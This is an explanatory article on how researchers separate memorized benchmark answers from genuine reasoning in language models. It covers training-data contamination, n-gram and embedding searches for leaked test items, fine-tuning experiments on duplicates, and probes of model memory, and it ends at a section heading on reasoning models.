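# Telling memorized recall from test-time reasoning in AI capability evaluations

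## Three ways a model can reach a correct answer

Researchers measure what a large language model can do mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers, and report the share of problems the model gets right. GSM8K, for example, contains grade-school arithmetic word problems, and MATH contains harder problems from math competitions. The answers are already public, so the score matters as evidence of how well the model would solve other problems of the same kind. That evidence is weaker if the model saw the test questions during training.

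Models that write out their reasoning before answering score far higher on mathematics, science and coding benchmarks than earlier models did. Part of a score can come from answers or solutions seen in training and part from computation done while answering, and the score alone does not show how much comes from each. The split matters for forecasts of AI progress, which often extrapolate benchmark scores or a model's time horizon (the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans).

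### How models learn and how they answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) splits training into two stages. In pretraining, a developer runs the network on billions or trillions of examples, many of them from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's connections (its weights) to reduce its errors. Post-training then refines the result. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, while reinforcement learning rewards some outputs and penalizes others. For mathematics and code, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and rewards correct ones. The training cutoff is the date after which nothing entered the model's training data.

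A trained model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it runs the text so far through its layers once, which is called a forward pass. The new token is then added to the text for the next pass, so the model can use what it has written to store intermediate results. Written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), is the text a model produces before its final answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning before it answers.

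Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until it drowns. A system without written reasoning replied at once that the thing was a sugar cube. A reasoning system went through the lines, tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on coffee. The extra text costs extra computation. Test-time compute is the computation spent while answering, mostly by writing more reasoning or sampling more attempts. (Studies that sample several attempts often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct.)

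How much written reasoning helps depends heavily on the test. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) compares the same models with and without it. Qwen-7B, a small open model, went from 23.1% to 91.1% on GSM8K and from 16.8% to 84.3% on MATH. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, it rose only from 74.1% to 78.7%. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it fell from 74.4% to 45.7%, though the other two models in the comparison improved. The 23.1% that Qwen-7B scored on GSM8K without written steps could come from memory, arithmetic inside the network, or both.

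### One problem, three routes

A problem in *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) can illustrate the three ways. A stack of 6 books is 12 inches thick, and each inch holds 80 pages. How many pages does the average book have? The stack has 12 × 80 = 960 pages, so the average book has 960 ÷ 6 = 160 pages.

A model may output 160 by recall, which means producing an answer, or the decisive part of a solution, because it appeared in training. In this case, the training text contained the question and its answer, and the model's weights now link the two, so the model answers without multiplying. Lan and colleagues describe the link as a shortcut from the meaning of the question to the answer. The link can survive rewording, so the model may still output 160 when the same problem is about Maria and her pile of tomes.

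A model may also reach the answer by latent computation, working it out inside the network without writing steps down. Lan and colleagues nickname this ability a "superpower", but it has limits. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that because a forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, the number of steps that depend on one another cannot keep growing with the difficulty of the problem. A forward pass may have room for one multiplication and one division, but generally not for an open-ended search in which each step depends on the result of the previous one.

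Written reasoning gets around the limit. Once the model has written 960, that number is part of its input, and later passes only have to divide it by 6. Nwadike and colleagues cite a theoretical result that supports this. In an idealized setting, a transformer (the standard design for language models) allowed to write t(n) tokens on an input of length n can simulate any computation that a Turing machine (the textbook abstraction of a computer) completes in t(n) steps.

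Suppose the model writes that 12 times 80 is 960, that 960 divided by 6 is 160, and that the answer is 160. Every step is correct. The model may have needed the 960 to reach the answer, or it may have recalled 160 from a memorized link between the question and the answer and then written steps that fit. It may also have computed 160 internally before writing the first line, or recalled the two lines of arithmetic as a memorized solution. Nwadike and colleagues therefore distinguish between validity and faithfulness. A reasoning text is valid if its steps are correct, and faithful if it reflects what the model actually relied on. A reader can check validity by redoing the arithmetic, but this doesn't show whether the text is faithful.

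When a model answers correctly without writing out any steps, it may have recalled the answer or computed it internally. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took school problems that three reasoning models had solved with no reasoning text in at least one of ten attempts, and changed one number in each problem to make the old answer wrong. The models still gave the old answer for roughly 30% of the problems in most of the 11 languages tested. They did so less often when they could write out their reasoning. In English, the share for the largest model fell from 32% to 20%. Liu and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound on memorization, because about a tenth of the edited problems turned out to have the same answer as before. They conclude that the models mostly recompute, which goes a little beyond the evidence,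 since a model that stops giving the old answer has not necessarily found the new one. Still, the models seem to use both recall and latent computation, and the resulting answers look identical.

Even a gain that clearly comes from letting a model reason in writing has more than one possible cause. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, points out that a model told to reason in writing gets the content of the text, a different path through its internal states, and more computation, all at once. On some tasks, replacing the steps with meaningless filler preserves much of the gain, which is evidence that the extra computation matters. Wang thinks the internal states account for most of the gain in ordinary cases, but concedes that few studies hold the amount of computation fixed while varying the rest.

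### Answers, solutions and methods

Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies of them in training data. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, list the usual ways it happens. Web scrapers collect the benchmark's own files. Blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups repeat the problems in other words. Fine-tuning sets include questions much like those on the test. Sometimes a developer deliberately trains on the test to climb a leaderboard. Soft contamination, which is harder to find, occurs when training data contains items that mean the same as test items, or are typical of the test, but don't match their wording.

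A model can learn more or less specific things from such data. It can memorize the answer, 160. It can memorize the solution to this particular problem, which adds little for the books, but for a competition problem the solution may be the one unexpected substitution that makes the remaining steps routine. Or it can learn a general method, which here is to find the total and then divide by the number of items. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) studies the difference between the first two by testing whether a model's memory is anchored to the final answer or to the learned text of the reasoning chain.

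Only remembered answers and remembered solutions count as harmful contamination. A remembered answer helps with one problem, and a remembered solution helps with that problem and perhaps its near copies, so a score built on them overstates how well the model will do on new problems of the same kind. A general method works on those new problems too. Lan and colleagues also count it as real capability if practice on altered problems lets a model solve a hidden version. Recalling a fact can be real capability as well. For example, one MMLU question asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, and a model that remembers "appeal to ignorance" from a logic textbook has the knowledge the question tests.

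Nwadike and colleagues are stricter, and use "task contamination" for cases where the benchmark's training examples were in the pretraining data. They compare a hypothetical model that has seen 3 problems in the style of GSM8K with another that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through the next problem, while the second may solve it by something like muscle memory. This is a fair objection to calling GSM8K a test of reasoning. It is a weaker objection to the score as a measure of school arithmetic, since a model that reliably solves new problems has that skill, however it learned it. But a high GSM8K score doesn't show that the model can solve unfamiliar kinds of problem.

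### Seen and new problems, with and without reasoning

Two comparisons help distinguish the sources of correct answers. One is between problems the model may have seen and matched problems it has not seen. The other is between answers given after written reasoning and answers given immediately. Together they form a two-by-two table, and most studies of the subject fill in part of it. The figures below are invented.

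| Invented example | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning | Reasoning gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seen problems | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| New problems | 20% | 85% | 65 points |
| Recall gap | 30 points | 5 points | |

The recall gap is accuracy on problems a model may have seen minus accuracy on matched problems it has not seen. The reasoning gain is accuracy with written reasoning minus accuracy without it, on the same problems. Zero-CoT accuracy is accuracy when the model must give its final answer immediately, here 50% on seen problems and 20% on new ones. The model has no remembered answers to the new problems and no room to write out its reasoning, so the 20% is an estimate of latent computation. The additional 30 points on seen problems then come from recall.

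With written reasoning, the recall gap shrinks from 30 points to 5. The model still has the same answers memorized, but it can now work out most of those problems, so memorization adds little to its score. In an ordinary benchmark run, with reasoning on, memorization would inflate the score by only 5 points, which would hide the fact that the model has memorized many of the answers. This is why the Zero-CoT Probe, Lan and colleagues' contamination test, examines answers given without reasoning.

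Written reasoning adds 65 points on new problems but only 40 on seen ones, so measuring the gain on a leaked benchmark would understate how much reasoning helps. The reasoning is about equally effective in both rows. Without writing, the model fails 50 of 100 seen problems, and writing makes up 40 of those, or 80%. On new problems it fails 80 of 100, and writing makes up 65, or 81%. The gain is smaller on seen problems because leaked answers already let the model solve more of them without writing. The gains differ by 25 points, which necessarily equals the amount by which writing narrows the recall gap.

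The 90% can't be split into points from recall and points from reasoning, because a problem that the model both remembers and can work out belongs to both. A small gap in the left-hand column also doesn't completely rule out recall. If the model has stored the text of a solution but no direct link from question to answer, the memory may help only once it starts to write, and the recall gap would then be larger with reasoning than without.

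### What the table needs

The seen and new problems must be equally hard. A common way to match them is to write variants, which are test problems altered so that the answer changes but the difficulty should not. In Lan and colleagues' variant of the book problem, Emily has 5 notebooks in a 15-inch stack at 90 pages to the inch, and the answer is 270. Lan and colleagues had five students compare originals with variants, and they judged 93 of 100 GSM8K pairs and 94 of 100 MATH pairs equally difficult. They also found that one model, Qwen2.5-Math, scored about the same on both versions of GSM8K when it could reason in writing, 95.8% and 96.2%. This second check is weak because scores so close to 100% leave little room for a difference to show, and 15 × 90 may well be harder than 12 × 80 for a network to compute internally, even if both are trivial on paper. GSM1K, a benchmark published after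 the model's training cutoff, provides a better check. Without written reasoning, the model scored 23.3% on its original questions and 22.2% on variants. If changing the numbers made problems much harder to answer immediately, a gap should have appeared there too.

The answers in the "without" cells must also actually be produced without reasoning. With an open model, a researcher can begin the reply with the words that introduce the final answer, so that the model writes only the answer. With a closed model, the researcher usually has to ask for a direct answer, and the model may not comply. Lan and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o answered directly in 92.8% to 100% of cases, depending on the problem set, and GPT-5.1 in 98.6% to 100%. They warn that such requests may work less well as developers train commercial models more heavily to reason step by step.

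Last, the new problems must be unfamiliar to the model, and a variant is only partly unfamiliar. Changing the numbers in the book problem makes a memorized answer of 160 useless, but a model that memorized the solution can still multiply the thickness by the pages per inch and divide by the number of books. A recall gap measured against variants therefore detects memorized answers much better than memorized solutions. Problems written after the training cutoff guard against both, unless their writers reused an older idea.

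## Searching training data for test questions

The most direct way to find out whether a model could have memorized a problem is to look for the problem in its training data. Developers run such searches to delete what they find, a step they call decontamination. Outside researchers can search only the few corpora that developers publish. The data is far too large to read, so both groups have to use a program to identify which texts match a test question.

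### Matching the words

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes three filters. One removes every document that contains five or more test questions copied exactly, together with their answers. This suits multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, where a leaked file is likely to list many short questions. This filter would not remove a forum post that quotes a single question.

Documents rarely contain the whole of a longer problem, so Anthropic searches for longer problems by comparing n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. A program records every run of 20 consecutive tokens in each test item and training document. Anthropic then drops any document whose 20-grams overlap by more than 40% with those of a test.

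Anthropic's other filter drops documents that contain a canary string, an arbitrary sequence of characters that a benchmark's creators put in its files to mark them as off limits for training. The filter misses copies of the questions that lack the string, and someone who pastes a problem into a blog post may well leave it out.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, explains how to make n-gram matching practical on a large corpus. A program indexes every 8-gram in the test items, storing each as a short code, and then looks up the 8-grams from each training document in that index. The K2-Horizon team scanned its data for 208 benchmarks this way, and even in the worst-affected dataset only 0.026% of documents matched.

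Short windows flag stock phrases. *SRPO* (2026), a paper on a training method, reports an 8-gram search that flagged 3 of the 500 problems in a subset of MATH, all because of common wording such as "find the value of x such that". Longer windows avoid these false matches but miss copies with small changes. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), a paper on synthetic textbooks, uses 13-grams and flags a document for even one match, so its counts are an upper bound on word-for-word leaks, though the search can't rule out paraphrases.

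The book problem shows why. Its first sentence was "A stack of 6 books is 12 inches thick, and each inch holds 80 pages." If each word counts as one token, the sentence has 15 tokens and eight 8-grams, all of which contain the eighth word, "inches". Changing "12 inches thick" to "12 in. thick" leaves no 8-gram intact. A fuller paraphrase, such as "Six books piled up measure 12 inches, at 80 pages to the inch," poses the same problem but shares no run of more than two words with the original. A 20-token window is even easier to break. The whole problem, including its closing question, has 23 tokens and only four 20-grams, and changing any word from the fourth to the twentieth breaks all four. Anthropic found that all its filters had missed rephrased questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

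### Matching the meaning

Embedding search can find paraphrases. An embedding model is trained to convert texts into vectors (long lists of numbers) that point in similar directions when the texts have similar meanings. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which for vectors a and b is a · b / (|a| |b|). It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

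In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. They embedded 1% of the pretraining data and all the data used to fine-tune the model's Instruct version, then compared the embedding of each text with that of each test problem. Two embeddings can be close merely because the texts share a topic, so for each problem the researchers had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge whether any of the 100 closest texts was a semantic duplicate, meaning it had the same content as the problem.

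One such duplicate is of an exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, which asks for a function to flatten a nested list. The benchmark's solution keeps a stack of items still to process, while the version in the training data calls the function again on each inner list. An n-gram filter would probably miss the match, but a model that has learned either version can do the exercise.

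Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 78% of the problems in CodeForces, a benchmark drawn from programming contests. A later version of the study, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), added a second check by Gemini 3 Pro and found duplicates for 76% of the CodeForces problems. The CodeForces figure would have been 28% if the researchers had examined only the closest text for each problem, and it would probably be higher if they had searched more than 1% of the pretraining data.

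The 78% figure doesn't show that this share of the contest problems had leaked, because the judge could count a text that covered only part of a problem, or a larger problem that contained it. People also often write similar exercises independently. Almost any large collection of Python code will show how to flatten a list, for example, so a figure of 100% for MBPP may reflect how ordinary the exercises are more than anything specific to the training data.

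The results for ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, are harder to dismiss. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles, and of 70% or more of those with grids of 4 × 4 or larger. (The later version of the paper gives 70% for the whole test.) Olmo 3's score rose from 28.4% before reinforcement learning to 32.9% after it. Spiesberger and colleagues think the increase probably came from training on the test puzzles. It may have, but reinforcement learning often improves reasoning anyway, and they had no version of the model trained without the copies for comparison.

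### Training on duplicates

To measure the effect directly, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. Some copies were exact, and others were retold or rewritten versions of the same problems. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied written reasoning for each. They used MBPP, ZebraLogic and the 250 long murder mysteries in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. Their search of Olmo 3's data had found no duplicates of the mysteries. To see whether any improvement carried over, they also ran a related test for each benchmark: True Detective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP.

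| Benchmark and training material | Score before | Half trained on | Held-out half | Related test, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3% → 27.7% |
| MuSR, retold | 66.0% | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3% → 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1% → 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, rewritten | 36.9% | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 50.1% → 49.3–50.7% |
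| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3% → 49.2% |
| MBPP, rewritten | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |

The clearest case of recall is MBPP with exact copies. The model gained about 17 points on the problems it had trained on and only 2 on the others, a recall gap of 14 points. On MuSR the gap was under one point. The model had evidently learned something general about solving MuSR mysteries, since it gained about as much on mysteries it had never seen. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization because the improvement stayed within the benchmark and True Detective scores barely changed.

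Suppose a developer trains a model on material resembling half of MuSR, and an auditor checking for contamination then tests the model on the other half. The auditor would find no recall gap and might conclude that the score was uncontaminated, even though the training had raised it by 20 points.

The evidence for weak transfer is mixed, however. Training on rewritten MBPP problems raised HumanEval scores by almost 12 points, which looks like a real gain in programming skill. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, so a flat score there is little evidence about transfer to other logic puzzles. The training examples also included reasoning by a much stronger model, and some of the gain on MuSR may come from imitating it. When the researchers trained on other texts from the corpus whose embeddings were close to MuSR's, scores stayed between 65% and 69%. But those texts weren't murder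 mysteries, so the comparison doesn't show how training on 125 unrelated mysteries with good worked solutions would have affected scores.

In a further experiment with less test-derived data, the researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with retold MuSR problems, four for each of 125 mysteries. In the later version of the study, three models trained on this mixture scored 13 to 17 points higher on those mysteries than the same models trained on clean data, and 10 to 11 points higher on the held-out half. In the first version, one of the three, Qwen3, had shown no held-out gain. Olmo 3 gained 11 points on the held-out half from retold problems but essentially nothing from exact copies. The varied wording may have pushed the model to learn the method for solving the problems.

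Spiesberger and colleagues describe this dose as realistic, but they derived it from MBPP. About 40% of the 0.1% of texts closest to a given MBPP problem were duplicates of it, or 4 in every 10,000 texts. MBPP exercises are among the most common programming problems, whereas the search had found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The experiment shows how such a dose affects a model late in its training, but not that training data contain this many duplicates for most hard benchmarks.

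### How much a leaked copy is worth

The effect of a copied test question also depends on how much other data the model trains on. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They inserted some questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into the training data up to 144 times and kept 10,000 others out. They measured the amount of training in multiples of "Chinchilla", a standard ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

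At that ratio, leaks greatly raised accuracy. The largest model got 52% of the held-out questions right, compared with 68% of those that appeared four times in its training data, 82% of those that appeared 12 times and 95% of those that appeared 144 times. But the effect shrank as the amount of training data grew. For a model with 124 million parameters, 12 copies of a question raised accuracy by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla ratio and had no detectable effect at 15 times the ratio. Many modern models are trained well beyond the Chinchilla ratio. OLMo-7B, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, was trained at 17.5 times the ratio.

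The reason is that models can forget test questions as training continues. When Bordt and colleagues inserted all the copies early and then continued on fresh data, even 144 copies had no remaining effect after further training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens. When they instead kept repeating the same 100 million tokens, some of the effect remained. They also showed a partly trained OLMo-7B four copies of each question from four benchmarks. Its scores rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of the gain was gone after 13% of the remaining training.

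Part of the mechanism is a setting known as weight decay. At each training step, the usual optimizer multiplies all the weights by 1 − γλ, where γ is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting, before it adds the new update. The contribution of an update made at step s therefore shrinks by step t to

(1 − γₛ₊₁λ)(1 − γₛ₊₂λ) … (1 − γₜλ)

of its original size. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, for example, each step removes only 0.003%, but after 100,000 steps about 5% of the original contribution is left. In the experiments, models forgot test questions faster than this product shrank. Bordt and colleagues used it to estimate that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B, a much larger model, the first 10%. These are rough estimates, since they come from the training settings alone. Even if they are right, most of Llama's data came late enough to leave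 a trace.

Other experiments have found that leaked test questions can raise scores sharply. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) put between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set into the pretraining data of small models, then had the models write out solutions. Up to 10 copies made little difference to accuracy, but at about 100 copies scores jumped to near the maximum. Accuracy fell back to roughly zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, which shows that the models had been recalling memorized solutions. These models had at most 344 million parameters and could solve almost no MATH problems without the leak, so the result doesn't show that a larger model would learn equally little from the copies.

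*The Contamination Paradox* (Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to reconcile the large effects with the vanishing ones. It argues that memorization depends on a model's capacity (its number of parameters) and its incentive (how much memorizing the test reduces the error that training minimizes). The incentive depends on the dose, which is the share of training tokens that come from the test. In one of Bordt's setups, a single copy of 10,000 questions came to about half a million tokens out of 15.5 billion, or 0.003%. In the 2.46 trillion tokens of OLMo-7B, the same half-million tokens would be 0.00002%. Memorizing them would reduce the training error much less, so the effect of the same leak can be large in one training run and negligible in another.

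This account works if the leak stays the same size while the corpus grows. Spiesberger and colleagues expect the number of test items and near copies to grow along with the corpus. If both grow tenfold, the leaked items make up the same share of the corpus, and a model with more parameters has more capacity to memorize them. Researchers can't tell which case is closer to the truth for frontier models without access to those models' training data.

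Memorization depends on timing as well as dose. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models with the same texts inserted at different times. A model trained on them only in the first quarter of training did not memorize them, while one trained on them only in the last quarter memorized more than a model trained on them throughout. Forgetting therefore can't be counted on to offset a leak in fine-tuning or reinforcement learning data, where Olmo 3's copies of ZebraLogic were, because that data comes after pretraining.

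The Hubble models also complicate the finding about paraphrases, because models pretrained on paraphrased MMLU questions still failed to answer the originals. This result may differ from the MuSR result because Hubble's paraphrases lacked the worked reasoning in Olmo 3's examples, or because Olmo 3's examples came at the end of its training.

### Presence and use

Finding a question in the training data does not prove that a model used it. At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's puzzles were in Olmo 3's training data, and the model solved 32.9% of the test. Even if every puzzle it solved was in the data, it failed on other puzzles from the data that made up at least 16.6% of the test. Reinforcement learning may be an inefficient way to memorize answers, because it typically doesn't show the model the stored solution.

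When a model solves a problem from its training data, it might have solved the problem anyway. Discarding the leaked questions and scoring the model on the rest works only if the leaked questions are typical. If the harder ones leaked, the remaining test is easier and the corrected score is too high. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers deliberately plant a random selection of test questions in the training data, each a known number of times. Because the selection is random, the developer can calibrate how strongly the model shows signs of memory for a planted question, and then estimate what it would have scored without any leak. In the paper's simulations, correcting for hard leaked questions also required an estimate of each question's difficulty.

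Only a developer can do this, and outsiders can't run the basic search on most frontier models either, because the companies keep their training data private. Those corpora are larger than Olmo 3's and probably contain more synthetic rewordings of existing text, so the Olmo 3 figures may be too low for them, or too high where a company filters more carefully. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against treating Olmo 3 as unusually contaminated, since they found the duplicates only because its developers had published the data. For a closed model, outside researchers have to look for signs of memorization in the model's answers.

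## Probing a model for memory of a test

Alibaba and Meta don't fully disclose the training data for their Qwen and Llama models, but they publish the weights, so anyone can measure the probability a model assigns to each token and examine the network's internal activations. With most commercial models, outsiders see only the output text. Researchers have built memory probes for both kinds of model.

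### Completing partial questions

A model that has memorized a test question may be able to complete it from the beginning alone. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tried this on six math tests while investigating why training with random rewards had improved Qwen's scores. One problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, asks how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and then reasoned to the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B instead wrote a question about divisors.

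Wu and colleagues measured two things. The completion rate is the share of problems for which the model restores the missing text exactly. Partial-question accuracy is the share for which its continuation contains the correct answer. These are the results when the models saw the first 60% of each problem:

| Model and test | Completion rate | Partial-question accuracy | Accuracy on full problems |
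| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0% | 2% | 7% |

The best evidence of memorization is Qwen's 0% completion rate on the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which is newer than the model. If Qwen were just good at guessing how math problems continue, it should have completed some of the new ones too. Similarly, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 6 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 and none of the 30 from 2025.

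The accuracy figures are weaker evidence. Llama3.1-8B solved only 1.6% of the full problems in this setup, so its 2.4% on partial problems is not evidence about its memory either way. The Instruct version, which Meta trained further to follow instructions, solved 43.6% of the full problems and 15.0% of the partial ones. The 15.0% is a more useful baseline and suggests that a model can sometimes infer or guess the answer without seeing the end of the question. Qwen's 2% on LiveMathBench is also hard to interpret, because it solved only 7% of those problems even when given the full text.

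A model can also remember a question without remembering its answer, then solve it in the ordinary way. Many of Qwen's continuations contained coherent reasoning. If Qwen solved the restored problems at its usual rate of 72.2%, they would account for about 39 of the 53.6 points (0.546 × 72.2). The rest could come from recalled answers, nearly exact completions, or the remembered problems being easier than average. The probe therefore gives good evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data, but it can't show how much of the 72.2% came from recall.

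Low completion rates are harder to interpret, especially for chat models. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the base version of Qwen3-14B completed the text of 43.6% of the problems and the post-trained version completed 7.4%, although both solved 74.0% of the full problems. Post-training teaches a model to respond to text instead of continuing it, so the drop may reflect this change in behavior more than a loss of memory. Auditors of commercial models have to work with post-trained versions, as OpenAI did when it probed models for memory of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

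### Guessing masked answer options

Multiple-choice tests allow a probe that suits chat models better. Reddy M and Karmakar hid one wrong option in each of 513 MMLU questions, told six models which option was correct, and asked them to write the hidden option. A model can use knowledge of the subject to pick the right answer, but not to work out how the test's writers worded a wrong one.

Five of the models restored the hidden option word for word in 13% to 21% of cases. Reddy M and Karmakar's headline figure is that 72.5% of questions showed signs of memorization, but this includes weaker signs, where the model reproduced at least half the words of the hidden option or filled in a word blanked out of the question. In the book problem, anyone could guess "inches" from the rest of the sentence. The study compares the blanked-word results with a chance rate of about 0.002%, based on picking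 the word at random from the whole vocabulary. A fluent reader would do far better than that without having seen the test.

Even an exact match can come from a pattern. If three options are "true, true", "true, false" and "false, true", the fourth is obviously "false, false". The sixth model, DeepSeek-R1, never restored an option exactly but matched at least half the words in 76.6% of cases, which Reddy M and Karmakar interpret as a distributed form of memorization. However, it answered only 29% of the original questions correctly in their related accuracy test, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so a fault in how they extracted its answers seems more likely than distributed memorization.

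The probe needs a baseline from questions the models can't have seen. *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) ran a version of the probe on math problems and flagged 11% to 22% of those it treated as unseen, depending on the model. If the false-alarm rate on MMLU were similar, false alarms would account for most of the exact-match result, but the two tests are too different to compare directly.

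### Likelihood tests

Pretraining raises the probability that a model assigns to its training text, and likelihood tests look for that trace. The simplest uses the loss, which for a text of T tokens is

loss = −(1/T) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁ … x_T₋₁)]

where each p is the probability that the model gives a token based on the tokens before it. A low loss may mean that the model has seen the text. It may also mean that the text is easy to predict, as a cliché is.

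Min-K% is meant to correct for this by averaging the log-probabilities of only the least probable K% of tokens. In the book problem, most words are fairly predictable, but the model can't infer from the rest of the sentence that there are 6 books or that each inch holds 80 pages. If the model gives even those numbers a high probability, the problem was probably in its training data. Another correction compares the model's loss with that of a reference model that did not train on the text, since both models would have a low loss on a cliché.

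Researchers usually report the accuracy of such tests as AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that the test gives a randomly chosen seen item a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. A perfect test has an AUROC of 100%, and random guessing has 50%.

Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, scored whole datasets on 11 open models with known training data. Min-K% had an AUROC of only 60%, well below two tests that measure how added context affects a model's predictions. If a dataset is unfamiliar, first showing the model other passages from it usually helps, because they reveal the format and vocabulary. If the model has memorized the dataset, the extra passages help less and can even disrupt recall. CoDeC, which measures this effect from token probabilities, reached 96%. Lau and colleagues' own version reached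 95% using only the model's predicted tokens, by counting how often the added passages made a wrong prediction right or a right one wrong.

However, Lau and colleagues' test failed on frontier models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, and produced the expected token at only about 1% of positions. On Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, the datasets the models had most likely seen scored about the same as material from 2026. More capable models also predict familiar kinds of text well without the extra passages, so adding them changes fewer predictions.

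A high AUROC on whole datasets may not help with a specific benchmark either. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, ran CoDeC and two other dataset-level tests on models with known training data, and only 201 of 335 checks gave the correct result. The three tests failed in different ways:

- LLM Dataset Inference compares a suspect dataset with one the model has not seen. It wrongly indicated that OLMo 2 had trained on the practice questions of MMLU and of DROP, a reading-comprehension test. The practice questions probably differ from the test questions in style or difficulty, and the method mistook that difference for memory.
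- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates its own unseen text for comparison. With only 2,000 examples to learn from, the generator wrote text that a simple classifier could easily tell from the real thing, and this difference swamped any sign of memory.
- CoDeC gave the training and test portions of the same dataset nearly identical scores. That is a serious limitation for benchmarks, because developers often train openly on the practice questions, as OLMo 2's did with GSM8K. An auditor needs to know whether they also trained on the test.

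### Tests that read internal activations

With access to the weights, researchers can also look at how an answer forms inside the network. LogitTrace, a method from He and colleagues, converts the activations after each layer into probabilities for the digits 0 to 9, as if that layer were the last. On problems the researchers labeled contaminated, the probabilities tended to concentrate on one digit in earlier layers. A small classifier trained on these patterns had an AUROC of 91% to 98% across four models. It also worked fairly well on rephrased problems, where it flagged 63% of the contaminated items for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 17% for a completion probe.

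But the labels make these figures hard to interpret. He and colleagues labeled a problem contaminated if it came from MATH-500 or an AIME contest up to 2024 and the model could complete its text. The clean problems came from AIME 2025, LiveMathBench and Minerva Math. The researchers describe all three as newer than the models, though Minerva Math dates from 2022. The two groups also differ greatly in difficulty. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 72% of MATH-500 but only 7% of LiveMathBench and 15% of Minerva Math. A network might settle on an answer early because the problem is easy, whether or not the problem was in its training data.

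He and colleagues also trained a model on a set of target problems without changing the detector. The share the detector flagged rose from 2.2% to as much as 45.1%, which is good evidence that exposure affects the signal. It still missed more than half of the problems, even though the model could by then complete 78.5% of them.

*A Narrowing Geometry in Contaminated Reasoning* reports that activations in contaminated models vary along fewer independent directions, which the study interprets as reliance on a narrower set of patterns. On leaked questions, the activations also share less information with the gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust the weights. These findings may help explain how contamination changes a model, but outsiders can't measure activations or gradients in a model whose weights are private.

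### Detection in reasoning models

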